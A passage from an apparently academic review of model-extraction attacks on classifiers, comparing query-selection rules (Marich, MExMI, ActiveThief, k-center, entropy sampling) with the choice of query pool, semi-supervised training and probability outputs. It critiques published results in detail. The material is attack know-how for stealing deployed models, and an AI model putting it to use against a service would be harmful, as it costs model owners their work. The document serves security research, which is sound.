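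Even so, these gains are measured against another selection rule. Entropy sampling with one network scored almost five points below random sampling on the same two victims, so k-center may mostly be making up for losses caused by the consensus score. Voting also seems to have hurt performance. On CUBS-200, five networks trained on queries chosen by voting did slightly worse than one network trained on random queries. Adding more selected data sometimes hurt individual networks too. Jindal and colleagues suggest that an image informative for one network may not be informative for another.

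### Marich: three filters in a row

Karmakar and Basu start from two aims. The substitute's predictions should follow the same distribution as the victim's, and they should carry as much information about the victim as possible. They bound both quantities with a single expression, which in this report's notation is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in Q}\big[\ell(f(x),\hat f(x))\big]+H\big(\hat f(Q)\big),$$

where Q is the set of queries, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy between the victim's answer and the substitute's prediction, and H is the entropy of the substitute's predictions. The attacker tries to make it as large as possible by training the substitute and by choosing the queries.

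Marich approximates this with three filters. After a random seed set, each round works as follows:

1. The attacker takes the B pool inputs with the highest entropy under the current substitute.
2. For each of these, they compute the gradient of the entropy with respect to the input, which describes how the substitute's doubt would change if the input changed. They group the gradients into K clusters, one per class, and keep the 80% of inputs closest to the cluster centres.
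3. They find the past queries on which the substitute disagrees most with the victim's answers, and keep the 80% of remaining candidates closest to those queries.

The attacker sends the remaining inputs, 64% of the original B, to the victim. The third filter uses only answers that the attacker already has, so it needs no extra queries. Karmakar and Basu run the fastest filter first because the first filter has to score the whole pool. In a timing test with 4,500 inputs, the entropy filter took 2 seconds, the gradient filter 11 and the mismatch filter 42.

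The theory supports the training objective better than it supports the filters. If the first term of the expression were used to choose queries, it would favour inputs on which the two models already agree, whereas the third filter selects inputs on which they disagree. Selecting for disagreement may still be a good heuristic.

The second filter is meant to make the batch diverse, but the printed formula adds up each candidate's squared distances to all the cluster centres. That sum is smallest for candidates near the average of the centres. An attacker who followed the formula literally would drop the 20% of candidates with the most unusual gradients, which removes outliers instead of adding variety. The paper's code may do something different.

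Marich's batches should also resemble those of plain entropy sampling. With B = 750, Marich sends 480 of the 750 highest-entropy inputs and entropy sampling would send the top 480, so with the same substitute the two batches would share at least 210 queries. The substitutes diverge in later rounds, but large differences in the results are still surprising.

### How much Marich gains

Karmakar and Basu used top-1 labels and compared Marich with random sampling and four standard rules at equal budgets. They wrote that they could not compare it with ActiveThief, which they believed needs the full probability vector. But Pal and colleagues used top-1 labels in their main ActiveThief experiments, and two of the four standard rules, entropy and k-center, are ActiveThief's. The comparison omits ActiveThief's DFAL and combined rules.

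The table gives the substitute's accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over ten runs, which few papers in this literature report. The first three victims classify MNIST digits, and the last two rows use the same CIFAR-10 victim, a ResNet with 91.8% accuracy. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters.

| Victim and substitute | Pool | Queries | Random | Entropy | K-center | Marich | Gain over random (points) |
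|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, same | EMNIST | 1,863 | 46.9 ± 5.7 | 49.4 ± 4.2 | 47.6 ± 6.3 | 74.0 ± 6.0 | +27.1 |
| Logistic regression, same | CIFAR-10 | 959 | 69.2 ± 3.7 | 79.1 ± 1.8 | 56.3 ± 8.0 | 81.1 ± 0.6 | +11.9 |
| Small convolutional network, same | EMNIST | 6,317 | 82.5 ± 4.9 | 83.9 ± 3.1 | 84.9 ± 2.4 | 86.8 ± 1.6 | +4.3 |
| ResNet, small convolutional network | ImageNet | 8,429 | 40.7 ± 2.6 | 40.1 ± 1.9 | 37.2 ± 3.4 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | +15.5 |
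| ResNet, pretrained ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 8,429 | 70.5 ± 2.0 | 69.9 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 0.1 | 71.7 ± 0.9 | +1.2 |

Marich had the highest average accuracy in all five set-ups, ahead of margin and least-confidence sampling. The 27-point gain is much larger than the variation between runs, but it is for logistic regression, a linear model much simpler than the image classifiers an attacker would usually want to copy.

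Some figures in the paper conflict. The main table gives 6,317 queries for the convolutional network on MNIST, and the appendix gives 1,863 for the same result. The settings listed for the attack imply about 6,300, so the larger number is probably right. The main text also gives 86.83% accuracy for logistic regression with CIFAR-10 queries, but that figure is for the convolutional network. The tables give 81.06% for logistic regression.

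The last two rows matter most for image classifiers. They use the same victim, pool and budget, and differ only in the substitute. With a small convolutional network, Marich gained 15.5 points over random sampling. With a pretrained ResNet-18, it gained 1.2 points, about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. Switching to the ResNet-18 raised the random-sampling result by almost 30 points. With that substitute, no ordinary selection rule beat random sampling by more than a quarter of a point.

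The 15.5-point gain also depends on a weak baseline, which left more room for improvement. With 8,429 random ImageNet queries, the small network reached 40.7% accuracy. In the ActiveThief experiments, a convolutional network trained on 10,000 random ImageNet queries with top-1 labels agreed with its CIFAR-10 victim on 63.8% of test images, which is higher than even Marich's 56.1%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and one score measures accuracy while the other measures agreement with the victim. The length of training probably explains part of the gap, since Karmakar and Basu trained the substitute for only 8 passes over the data in each round and Pal and colleagues for up to 1,000.

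The Marich paper argues that its attack is more efficient than ActiveThief because it uses fewer than 8,500 queries, while ActiveThief's smallest budget is 10,000. But the two attacks produce substitutes of different quality. A random sample of 10,000 ImageNet photographs was enough for 91.6% agreement on MNIST, while Marich's best MNIST substitute in the table had 86.8% accuracy.

Another concern is that Karmakar and Basu searched for the best seed size, batch size, batch growth and number of rounds for each Marich experiment but describe no similar search for the other rules. A real attacker would have to either choose these settings without the victim's test data or use queries on trial runs.

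The paper includes no experiment that removes one filter at a time and measures accuracy. It compares the filters only by running time, so readers cannot tell which of them produces the gain.

### MExMI: finding the victim's training images

Membership inference attacks try to tell whether an input was in a model's training set. They work because models tend to be more confident on inputs they were trained on. Xiao and colleagues use membership inference to improve extraction, because if the pool contains some of the victim's training images, an attacker who can recognise them can choose better queries.

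The attacker queries the victim with a random seed set and uses the probability outputs to train a membership classifier. One way is to train a "shadow" model on these outputs and then learn how its predictions on its own training images differ from its predictions on other images.

The membership classifier has three uses. Before each selection, a pre-filter applies it to the substitute's predictions for the pool and removes images that are unlikely to be training images. Entropy, k-center or DFAL then selects the batch from the rest. After each batch, a post-filter applies the classifier to the victim's answers and gives likely training images five times the weight of the others when training the substitute. After using up the query budget, the attacker adds semi-supervised training on the pool images that the classifier identifies as the victim's training data.

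The main victim is a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 96.1% accuracy, and the substitute has the same architecture. The budget is 16,000 queries in eight rounds. The pool combines 100,000 ImageNet images with the victim's entire training set of 50,000 images. The table gives average agreement over five trials, in per cent.

| Version | Entropy | K-center | DFAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveThief rule alone | 84.65 | 86.26 | 82.93 |
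| With pre-filter only | 85.38 | 85.84 | 86.17 |
| With post-filter only | 85.48 | 87.68 | 84.57 |
| With both filters | 89.10 | 90.16 | 90.14 |
| With both filters and semi-supervised training | 92.41 | 94.06 | 94.07 |
| ActiveThief rule, pool of victim's training images only | 93.31 | 93.71 | 93.66 |

The headline gain of 11.1 points came with DFAL, which had the weakest baseline. The full attack gained 7.8 points with both k-center and entropy. Semi-supervised training accounts for 3.3 to 3.9 points of each gain, and the two filters together account for the other 3.9 to 7.2. Only the pre-filter determines which images the attacker sends. Used alone, it gained 0.7 points with entropy and 3.2 with DFAL, but lost 0.4 with k-center. The two filters together gained more than the sum of their separate gains, which Xiao and colleagues take as evidence that they reinforce each other.

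They also tested ordinary training improvements on the version with both filters. Altering the training images in more varied ways (richer data augmentation) raised agreement by about one point, and training several substitutes and averaging them raised it by another 1.5 to 1.8 points. Neither changes how the attacker selects queries, but together they raised agreement more than the pre-filter alone did when used with entropy or k-center.

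The attack was not compared with random sampling. Random sampling might do quite well in the default pool, because a random draw of 16,000 images would include about 5,300 of the victim's own training images. Without that comparison, the results do not show whether the ActiveThief rules beat random sampling in this pool, and the attack's improvement over random sampling could be larger or smaller than 11 points.

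### What the pool contributes to MExMI

Xiao and colleagues repeated the DFAL experiment with fewer of the victim's training images in the pool, keeping the pool at 150,000 images. The table gives agreement in per cent, and the last column gives the difference between the full attack and ActiveThief.

| Victim's training images in the pool | ActiveThief (DFAL) | Pre-filter only | Both filters | Full MExMI | Gain (points) |
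|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.30 | 74.23 | 77.40 | 79.11 | +2.8 |
| 25% | 81.07 | 83.91 | 89.99 | 92.91 | +11.8 |
| 33% | 82.93 | 86.17 | 90.14 | 94.07 | +11.1 |

When the pool contained none of the victim's training images, the gain fell from 11 points to 2.8, and 1.7 of those came from the semi-supervised stage. The pre-filter alone did worse than plain DFAL, because it found no training images and discarded most of the pool. An attacker would rarely hold a service's private training set, so this setting is closer to a normal attack. Xiao and colleagues say they mixed the training images into the pool mainly to measure membership inference.

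A separate experiment suggests that having the victim's exact training images in the pool matters less than having images of the same kind. The experiment used ActiveThief to attack a victim trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Agreement was 92.3% when the pool was those same images and 90.3% when it was 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images.

In the default pool, all the CIFAR-10 images are training images and none of the ImageNet images are, so a filter that only separated CIFAR-10 images from the rest would work just as well. MExMI's large gains may therefore come mostly from finding in-distribution data, as the gains of the adaptive policy in Knockoff Nets did. Adding CIFAR-10 images that were not used for training to the pool could test this, but the experiments do not include such a pool.

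Even when the victim returned only the score of its top class, rather than full probabilities, the full attack beat ActiveThief by 11.5 points in the default pool. Xiao and colleagues also attacked a house-number classifier that they had trained on Huawei's ModelArts cloud service, without knowing its architecture. With 7,000 queries, the attack reached 90.3% agreement, and 89.5% without semi-supervised training.

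### From points to queries

The tables for these attacks give results at only one final budget per experiment, so they can't be used to calculate how many queries the attacks save. The saving could be large on CUBS-200, where the ensemble with k-center is 13 points ahead of random sampling. But an attacker could also get part of that lead by training more networks on random queries, which takes more computation but no extra queries.

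For the same reason, a large gain at a fixed budget can be real and still be weak evidence about the selection method. A better ensemble or semi-supervised training helps the attacker get more out of the same answers, and both work with any way of choosing queries, including random sampling.

### Methods from 2024 to 2026

Some later work tries to save queries by using the unqueried data. *SwiftThief* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2024) trains the substitute with contrastive learning on both queried and unqueried inputs. Contrastive learning teaches a network to represent two altered copies of one image alike and different images differently. It needs no labels, so the substitute can also learn from inputs the attacker never queries. *Model extraction via active learning by fusing prior and posterior knowledge* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to ActiveThief and aims to reduce the number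 of queries by using knowledge from unlabelled data in the active-learning process itself.

*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation Towards Data-Free Model Stealing* generates query images instead of selecting them from a pool. Its method, QEDG, works with a victim that returns only top-1 labels. Earlier generators often produced images that the substitute already classified with high confidence, so querying them added little information about the victim. QEDG uses two loss functions to push the generated images close to the decision boundary and spread them evenly along it across classes. These are roughly the goals of DFAL and k-center. QEDG also creates altered copies of the images to get more training signal from each answer without further queries. The gain from these copies, like that from the altered copies in the original DFAL, comes from augmentation and not from the choice of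 queries.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *LoMime*, reverse the order of MExMI. They use active sampling to extract a copy of a victim that returns only labels, then use the copy to infer which data the victim was trained on. Existing label-only attacks need many queries for each input they test, and an attacker with a copy can run those tests on it instead. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Wang and Luan (2026), likewise describes extraction as a step towards recovering training data. For that purpose, a selection rule is useful if it preserves traces of the victim's training set in the copy, which agreement on test images measures only indirectly. Karmakar and Basu tested this directly on the ResNet victim with the pretrained substitute. Membership inference was 90.4% accurate on the Marich copy and 90.1% accurate on the copy trained with random queries.

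## The case that the pool matters more than the selection rule

MExMI gained about 11 points over ActiveThief when a third of its pool came from the victim's training set, and 2.8 points when none of it did. The adaptive policy in Knockoff Nets also did best when the victim's own images were in the pool. Shafran and colleagues define an attacker by its in-distribution data, its other data and its selection policy, and argue that in extraction generally the in-distribution data "dominates other factors like the attack policy". They conclude that people often exaggerate the threat from extraction, because an attacker who already has such data bears costs similar to those of the victim's owner.

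### When an unrelated query teaches something

The argument starts from a toy classifier that separates two classes with one line, y = αx. The attacker cares only about inputs with x between 20 and 80, but does not know that range. Two queries at any values of x are enough to find α, so an input at x = 95 is as useful as one at x = 50.

Now suppose the victim follows a different line below 20 and another above 80, each with its own slope and intercept. The attacker has five numbers to find and needs at least six queries. With two extra lines in each outer region, the attacker has nine numbers to find and needs ten queries. The classifier is the same between 20 and 80, but copying it takes five times as many queries.

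Unrelated queries help only if the victim's behaviour on them carries over to the inputs the attacker cares about. Shafran and colleagues say that most attacks rely on this without testing it.

They also argue that a clever policy cannot avoid the problem, because separating relevant from irrelevant inputs takes the knowledge the attacker lacks. They adapt a result by Florian Tramèr, who showed that reliably detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly. An attacker with a reliable detector of in-distribution inputs could already classify without the victim if they also had labels, and otherwise needs the victim only for labels.

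This argument concerns detectors that are right about nearly every input, but an attacker benefits from a much less accurate one. The Knockoff Nets policy found bird photographs that made up 0.3% of its pool by following the victim's confidence, and it did not need to classify each image correctly.

### Fixed budget, different data

In their main experiments, Shafran and colleagues gave every attacker a query budget equal to the size of the victim's training set and varied the data. One victim is a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy, for which the budget is 50,000 queries. The other, with 83.64% accuracy, classifies MNLI sentence pairs by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Both victims return probabilities.

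The baseline attacker holds a random share of the victim's training images or sentences, without labels, and queries the victim only with those. The substitute reached 79.21% accuracy with 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 5,000 queries, and 92.09% with 50%. On MNLI, the same shares gave 77.85% and 81.94%.

Shafran and colleagues call the 10% result relatively high. On MNLI the substitute's accuracy is close to the victim's, but on CIFAR-10 the substitute makes more than four times as many errors. The CIFAR-10 result still compares well with ActiveThief, where 30,000 random ImageNet queries gave 76.8% agreement with a CIFAR-10 victim. The comparison is loose, because the networks, the scores and the type of answer all differ, but it suggests that one CIFAR-10 image can be as useful as several ImageNet ones.

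Other attackers filled the rest of the budget with out-of-distribution queries. For CIFAR-10, they used random pixels, photographs from other datasets (SVHN, which contains house numbers, and CIFAR-100), or images from DFME, an attack that trains a generator to make images on which the victim and substitute disagree. DFME had a budget of 20 million queries. For MNLI, they used random letters, random strings of real words, or sentences from Wikipedia.

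The filler helped most when in-distribution data was scarce. It raised accuracy by up to 50% for a CIFAR-10 attacker with 1% of the training set, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it. An appendix gives some of the underlying CIFAR-10 accuracies.

| In-distribution images | Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49,500 random-pixel images | 47.24% |
| 500 | 49,500 house-number photographs | 75.33% |
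| 5,000 | none | 79.21% |
| 5,000 | 45,000 random-pixel images | 82.56% |

After 5,000 queries with real images, another 45,000 random-pixel queries raised accuracy by 3.4 points. Interpolating between the baseline results, about 5,200 more CIFAR-10 images would have given the same improvement. The true number is probably lower, because accuracy rises fastest at small budgets. This supports the view that a query's value depends mostly on where the input comes from.

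The house-number row supports this case less well. An attacker with 500 CIFAR-10 images and a large set of photographs of house numbers came within four points of an attacker with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The unrelated photographs made up for most of the missing data, but the attacker used ten times as many queries. Shafran and colleagues accept that out-of-distribution queries can replace in-distribution data in this range. They object that this works only because the victim's answers on such inputs happen to be informative.

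The amount of data needed also depends on the task. For SVHN and SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, the baseline attacker extracted the victim with as little as 5% of the training data. The size of the victim network made almost no difference.

### A victim that misleads on unrelated inputs

Shafran and colleagues tested that objection by building a modified victim that returns false answers to queries it classifies as out-of-distribution. It works in four steps.

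1. The original victim classifies the query, with its probabilities softened so that it is less confident than usual.
2. If its top probability is above a threshold τ, the modified victim returns the genuine answer.
3. Otherwise it finds the nearest of several anchor points in a feature space. Each class has five anchors.
4. It swaps the anchor's class for a different one and returns scores typical of that other class.

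Inputs close together usually get the same false label, and the false scores look like real ones, so the answers give the attacker little sign that anything is wrong.

The attacker's accuracy fell to around or below the baseline, as if the extra queries had been useless or harmful. The drop was larger when the attacker had less in-distribution data. The substitute also agreed with the false labels more often than chance, so it had used some of its capacity to learn them. On MNLI the effect was weaker for Wikipedia sentences and strings of real words, because these share many words with the task data and the victim was confident about them too.

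The modified victim gave false answers to some in-distribution inputs, which limits how far the results apply to real services. The table shows how often this happened and the victim's resulting accuracy.

| Threshold τ | CIFAR-10, false answers | CIFAR-10, accuracy | MNLI, false answers | MNLI, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 95.5% | 0% | 83.6% |
| 75 | 7.4% | 91.4% | 9.1% | 81.9% |
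| 90 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 32.8% | 72.8% |
| 95 | 40.5% | 60.4% | 71.1% | 49.6% |
| 99 | 99.7% | 2.3% | 100% | 32.1% |

No owner would run a CIFAR-10 classifier with 60% accuracy when a 95% one is available, and Shafran and colleagues do not offer the modified victim as a defence. At the higher thresholds, some of the attacker's own in-distribution queries probably drew false answers too, so not all of the drop comes from the unrelated queries. The modified victim shows that attacks with unrelated pools depend on a property that a classifier need not have. Ordinary classifiers do have this property, so an attacker can use it against them.

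### What defenders of selection can reply

These experiments vary the data but keep the selection rule fixed. An appendix repeats some of them on three Knockoff Nets victims with a simplified version of the adaptive policy, but none of the experiments use uncertainty sampling, k-center or DFAL. The results show that data matters a great deal, but not that it "dominates", because the experiments do not measure how much the rule matters.

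The set-up also leaves little room for selection. The baseline attacker sends every in-distribution input they have. An attacker who has 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and fills the rest of the budget from CIFAR-100 sends nine in ten of its 50,000 training images. Selection can help only when the pool is much larger than the budget, as in ActiveThief, where the budget was 8% to 25% of the image pool.

A defender of selection rules can add that an attacker can apply one to whatever pool they have, since it takes computation but no extra queries. If better data adds twenty points and better selection adds two, the attacker still wants the two points. On the flat part of the curve, a two-point gain can save a third of the queries.

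The adaptive policy is also a problem for the claim. On the bird classifier, it matched random sampling from the same mixed pool with about a sixth of the queries, because it found the in-distribution images. In that case, the policy determined how much in-distribution data the attacker used.

None of this shows that the selection rule matters as much as the pool. Testing that requires comparing the effect of changing the pool with the effect of changing the rule.

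### How far the pool and the rule move agreement

ActiveThief allows such a comparison because Pal and colleagues also queried each victim with 100,000 inputs of uniform noise, or randomly drawn words for text. The table compares the results with those from 10,000 queries drawn at random from the public pool (ImageNet or Wikipedia) and from 10,000 queries chosen by the best selection rule. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the Fashion-MNIST results come from the 2019 preprint.

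| Victim | Noise, 100,000 | Random from public pool, 10,000 | Gain from the pool (points) | Further gain from the best rule (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.56% | 91.64% | +71.1 | +4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62% | 63.75% | +53.1 | +0.5 |
| GTSRB | 45.53% | 67.72% | +22.2 | +5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17.55% | 62.36% | +44.8 | +11.2 |
| MR | 75.79% | 76.45% | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| IMDB | 53.23% | 71.67% | +18.4 | +6.0 |
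| AG News | 35.50% | 74.51% | +39.0 | +1.4 |

Changing the pool mattered far more than changing the selection rule on six of the seven victims. The exception is MR, which classifies single statements from film reviews. Random words did almost as well as Wikipedia passages on MR, probably because a single word such as "dull" or "superb" often determines the label. Shafran and colleagues similarly found that meaningless strings of real words were useful queries on MNLI.

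Noise is the worst pool an attacker could pick, so the table exaggerates how much the choice of pool matters to real attackers. The differences between more realistic pools are smaller but still large. In the CIFAR-10 attack by Oliynyk and colleagues, switching from CIFAR-10 queries to the related CINIC-10 lowered agreement by about six points, and switching to generated images lowered it by almost 18. By comparison, k-center's average gain over random sampling on CIFAR-10 in ActiveThief was one point.

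A pool's diversity appears to matter as well as its resemblance to the victim's data. ActiveThief did worse with CIFAR-10 as the pool than with ImageNet, and Pal and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 as less diverse. They omitted the figures, so the size of the difference is unknown. The result presumably comes from victims trained on other data, since CIFAR-10 images would be in-distribution for the CIFAR-10 victim. Both pools are unrelated to the data those other victims were trained on.

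### Attackers without pretrained models or enough data

Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, studied weaker attackers, who had neither a pretrained network nor enough in-distribution data. They found that pretraining mattered more than either the pool or the selection rule, which complicates the claim about data.

They repeated the random version of Knockoff Nets on Caltech256, sending 10,000 of its images to a victim with 78.4% accuracy. A substitute pretrained on ImageNet reached 78.1%, while the same network starting from random weights reached 20.1%. Both used in-distribution queries, so the 58-point difference came from the starting weights. Without pretraining, a small substitute for a stronger victim did better with 100,000 ImageNet images (29.7%) than with 10,000 in-distribution images from Caltech256 (22.4%).

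The Caltech256 attack is an extreme case, because 10,000 queries give only about 39 images for each of the 256 classes, too few to train a large network from scratch. But many extraction experiments use pretrained substitutes, including those of Shafran and colleagues on the Knockoff Nets victims. The results they attribute to a small amount of in-distribution data may therefore depend on the substitute's pretraining on 1.2 million ImageNet images.

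Zhang and colleagues also tested how unrelated a pool can be and still work, using victims trained on Fashion-MNIST that return probabilities. Querying with MNIST digits gave a substitute with 66.7% accuracy on clothing. They then removed whole classes from an otherwise in-distribution pool. With eight of the ten classes missing, the substitute still correctly classified 68.7% of the test images from those eight. When they also removed every image to which the victim assigned more than 10% probability of a missing class, the figure fell to 16.9%. Much of the substitute's accuracy on the missing classes therefore came from images that, by the victim's probabilities, slightly resembled them.

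One of their experiments changes both the data and the policy, which makes it a more direct test of the disputed claim. The attacker has 10,000 queries and either no data or 20 unlabelled Fashion-MNIST images. The queries are altered images, and for each one a controller decides which class scores to aim for and how strong the alteration should be. The controller either chooses at random or learns from the victim's answers by reinforcement learning. A third version uses random noise to generate queries. The table gives the substitute's accuracy in per cent.

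| Query generation | No data | 20 images | Gain from the images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 32.9 ± 8.0 | 62.2 ± 5.3 | +29.3 |
| Random controller | 44.2 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 2.5 | +28.5 |
| Learned controller | 54.7 ± 1.4 | 75.2 ± 1.8 | +20.5 |

Twenty images added 20 to 29 points. Replacing the random controller with the learned one added 10.5 points without data and 2.5 points with it, though the 2.5-point gain is about as large as the variation between runs. Here the data mattered more than the policy, which helped most when the attacker had no data. But the controller generates queries rather than choosing them from a pool, so the result applies to uncertainty sampling or k-center only by analogy.

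### Selection rules on a pool full of irrelevant inputs

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes active-learning attacks as choosing from a pool of unlabelled, in-distribution examples. But if the attacker's pool is a public collection of photographs, most of it may be unrelated to the victim's task.

Suppose a share r of the pool is relevant, and irrelevant inputs are ω times as likely as relevant ones to be among the most uncertain. The share of relevant inputs in a batch chosen by uncertainty sampling is then

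$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)\,\omega}.$$

Under random sampling, the expected fraction of relevant queries is r, the same as in the pool. If a tenth of the pool is relevant and the attacker selects 1,400 queries at random, about 140 will be relevant. Uncertainty sampling finds 38 if unfamiliar inputs confuse the substitute so that ω = 4. It finds 431 if the substitute is confident about irrelevant inputs and unsure about relevant ones, so that ω = ¼.

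Either case can occur, although people often assume the first. Neural networks can be very confident about meaningless inputs. Shafran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 victim model gave more than 90% probability to one class for 59% of random-pixel images. When they softened its probabilities, the share fell to 0.00001%, so the apparent rarity of in-distribution inputs depends heavily on how the network scales its confidence. An attacker cannot tell from entropy scores alone whether ω is above or below 1.

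K-center instead distributes queries according to how much of the space a group of inputs covers, rather than how many inputs it has. The original version measures distance between the network's activations. From a pool of 90,000 varied photographs and 10,000 similar-looking traffic signs, it would pick mostly photographs, because the signs lie close together and a few centres cover them. If the relevant inputs are the more varied group, their share of the queries is larger than their share of the pool.

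ActiveThief's version of core-set selection compares inputs only by the substitute's predicted probabilities, so it can't distinguish a photograph from a sign if the substitute predicts, say, "speed limit 50" for both. If that class has no labelled example yet, the method may select an irrelevant photograph to represent it instead of a real sign.

Adding density to the score, as Zhu and colleagues proposed to avoid outliers, would not solve the problem, because density favours inputs with many neighbours. In a mostly irrelevant pool, these are typically irrelevant.

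The measurements are also mixed. With ImageNet as the pool for the traffic-sign victim, uncertainty sampling did no better than random sampling on average, while k-center gained 3.3 points. Orekondy and colleagues found that rewarding the victim's uncertainty did poorly in a mixed pool, and they blamed irrelevant images. The MExMI experiments come closest to measuring the pool's effect, since they varied the share of the victim's training images in the pool. DFAL's agreement fell from 82.9% to 76.3% as that share went from a third to zero. But those experiments had no random baseline, so they don't show whether a worse pool lowers DFAL's agreement more than it lowers random sampling's.

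### Training on the inputs that the attacker never sends

An attacker can also use the pool to save queries without any selection rule. After querying 250 images out of 50,000, the attacker can train on the other 49,750 with semi-supervised learning. Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that earlier work on label-efficient extraction had concentrated on active learning, and tried semi-supervised learning instead.

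One of their methods is MixMatch. The substitute guesses labels for unlabelled images, and the training blends labelled and unlabelled images together. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* describes the training objective as a weighted sum of two errors,

$$\sum_{(x,y)} H\big(y,\hat f(x)\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{(u,q)}\big\lVert q-\hat f(u)\big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

with cross-entropy for inputs x that have the victim's answer y, and squared error for inputs u that have only a guessed answer q. The weight λ sets how much the guesses count.

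Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker each victim's whole training set, without labels. The victims had 97.36% accuracy on SVHN and 95.75% on CIFAR-10. The table gives agreement in per cent. "Ordinary" means training only on the queried images.

| Queries | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, MixMatch | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 79.48 | 96.38 | 53.61 | 88.79 |
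| 1,000 | 89.87 | 97.45 | 73.96 | 91.39 |
| 4,000 | 94.71 | 97.61 | 87.37 | 93.99 |

On both victims, MixMatch with 250 queries beat ordinary training with 4,000, by margins much larger than the variation over five trials. MixMatch therefore needed at least about 94% fewer queries, compared with the roughly 20% reduction typical for k-center in ActiveThief.

The saving comes from the pool, which is as good as it could be. In Shafran and colleagues' terms, this attacker holds 100% of the in-distribution data and lacks only labels. They quote a price of four cents per human label, so 250 labels would cost ten dollars. Querying the victim model therefore saves this attacker very little money, unless labels for the task are expensive, as they are for medical scans.

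A larger experiment gave smaller gains. The victim was an ImageNet classifier trained with a billion Instagram images. The attacker queried it on about 130,000 ImageNet photographs, a tenth of the training set, and trained the substitute to predict how far each of the remaining images had been rotated. This task teaches the network useful features without labels. Agreement was measured as the share of test images on which the substitute's top five classes included the victim's prediction. The rotation task raised it from 86.4% to 88.2% for a 200-layer substitute, and by half a percentage point for a 50-layer one.

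Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, tested MixMatch on commercial services that recognise facial expressions. Their pool came from the same dataset as the test images, although the services' training data is unknown. MixMatch raised agreement with Microsoft's service by 1.1 points on average on one dataset and 1.4 on another, and raised agreement with Amazon's by 5.9 points.

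Liang and colleagues stress that these gains are smaller than those of Jagielski and colleagues. Pool size is a more likely reason for the difference than the victim's architecture. The CIFAR-10 attacker had 50,000 images, while the pool for Amazon's service had about 3,200. Liang and colleagues suggest that the earlier results came from a one-layer network, but the earlier MixMatch victims were wide residual networks with over 95% accuracy.

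Small gains in agreement can still mean a useful saving in queries. Interpolating between the published figures for random queries gives MixMatch a saving of 21% to 39% on the first Microsoft dataset and 30% to 61% on Amazon's service. These savings are at least as large as most of those from k-center in ActiveThief.

An attacker doing reconnaissance might not want to use MixMatch. With 2,048 queries to Amazon's service, it lowered the substitute's agreement with the victim on adversarial examples from 18.6% to 15.7%. Liang and colleagues suggest that blending images smooths the substitute's decision boundary, whereas matching the victim on adversarial examples requires copying the sharp bends in the victim's boundary.

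Semi-supervised training also depends on how relevant the pool is. When the pool contained none of the victim's training images, it added less than two points of agreement in both *Army of Thieves* and MExMI, and it sometimes lowered agreement in *Army of Thieves*.

Jagielski and colleagues call their method and active learning complementary, since an attacker can choose which inputs to query and still train on the others. They expect that selection could improve their results further, but they did not test the combination. It would have little room to help on SVHN, where 250 queries with MixMatch already give 96.4% agreement. The 250-query attack on CIFAR-10 leaves more room, at 88.8%, but uncertainty scores are least reliable when the substitute is trained on so few answers, here 25 per class.

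## Whether probability outputs change the value of selection

Semi-supervised training helps an attacker learn more from each answer. Probability outputs do too, because they contain more information than a label alone, so an attacker who receives them may have less need to choose queries carefully. *Army of Thieves*, Marich and the main ActiveThief experiments all used top-1 labels, and their results may not hold for a victim that returns probabilities.

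### What the extra numbers teach the substitute

Training on the cross-entropy moves the substitute's raw score for each class in proportion to

$$y_k-\hat f(x)_k ,$$

the gap between the victim's answer and the substitute's prediction. Suppose the victim's answer for a photograph is dog 0.50, fox 0.45, cat 0.05, and the substitute predicts 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the attacker sees only the label "dog", the gaps are +0.40, −0.30 and −0.10, so training raises the dog score and lowers the fox score. If the attacker sees the probabilities, the gaps are −0.10, +0.15 and −0.05, and training does the reverse. The substitute was already surer of "dog" than the victim, and the label makes it surer still.

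Probability outputs likely help because they move the substitute's scores in the right direction. Pal and colleagues suggest instead that they help because every query gives a signal to every output of the substitute, but a top-1 label also changes every score, as the example shows.

### Why selection might matter less

Take a victim with two classes and a single input feature x between 0 and 100, which gives the second class the probability $y=1/(1+e^{-(ax+b)})$. With top-1 labels, each query reveals only which side of the boundary it lies on. Random queries need about 200 labels to narrow the boundary's position to an interval one unit wide. An attacker who always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval needs 7, a saving of about 96%. With probabilities, each answer gives an equation,

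$$\log\frac{y}{1-y}=ax+b ,$$

and two queries at any two values of x determine a and b exactly. Selection then saves nothing.

The same reasoning applies to the last layer of a deep classifier. If h(x) is the vector of d features that enters this layer, then

$$\log\frac{y_j}{y_k}=(w_j-w_k)\cdot h(x)+(b_j-b_k),$$

where the w and b are the layer's weights and offsets. An attacker who knew h could recover all the differences between classes from d + 1 queries. For a ResNet-34, which has 512 such features, that is 513 queries, and almost any 513 different photographs would do. Real attackers don't know h, so this is a limiting case. It is most nearly true when victim and substitute start from the same pretrained network, as in Knockoff Nets.

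Probabilities may also weaken k-center's advantage in finding rare classes. If the victim labels no query "deer", an attacker with top-1 labels learns nothing about what a deer looks like, but one with probabilities may still learn something from a horse image to which the victim assigns an 8% probability of "deer".

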